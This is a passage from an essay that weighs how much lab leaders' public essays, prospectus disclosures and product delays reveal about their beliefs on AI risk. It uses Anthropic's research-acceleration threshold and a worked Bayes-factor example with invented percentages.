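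It can also help to decide in advance what will count as a warning, as DuPont did with CFCs. Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, so the company was already watching for what Amodei later named as his first concern. But people still had to agree on whether that acceleration had happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who had joined the 2021 dialogues and now worked at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

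### Why public statements are weak evidence of belief

The leaders published their essays when their companies had a lot to gain from appearing responsible. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a listing that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. Alberto reports that some people read even the September essay as marketing for the listing. Quartz described the January essay as partly a "positioning statement". These incentives do not show that Amodei was insincere, because a sincere leader could have published the same essays at the same times.

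The essays give outsiders only weak evidence of what lab leaders believe, as an example with invented percentages illustrates. Suppose that 80% of leaders who believe AI is very dangerous would call for a slowdown, and that 50% of those who do not believe it would also do so because it helps their company. The call has a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises an undecided observer's confidence in the leader's belief from 50% to about 62%. Now suppose that 40% of believers would delay a valuable product by several months, but only 5% of the others would. The delay has a Bayes factor of 8 and raises the same observer's confidence from 50% to 89%. Actions against a company's interests should generally be stronger evidence than essays.

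Outsiders may struggle to find out what a lab gave up by acting, or even whether it acted. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. But Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The prospectus is good evidence that the delay happened, but much weaker evidence of why Amodei chose it.

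Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by doing so. If he is right, the company acted more cautiously than its policy required during the same months in which it dropped its promise to pause. But he first described the lost lead publicly in October, when doing so supported his case.

A company's public claims can also be more definite than its private ones. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public claim matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty that would have interested outsiders most.

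Statements that conflict with a leader's earlier views might deserve more weight. In a post included in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that limiting superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". But readers tend to trust people who seem to be arguing against their own inclinations, so a leader who wanted to be convincing could have good reason to write this.

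It might be more informative for Amodei to say, as Mowshowitz wants him to, whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. In November, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and people can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would remove only the first reason. If Amodei would still oppose it, then he and his critics disagree about AI itself, and promises from his rivals would not be enough to make him stop.
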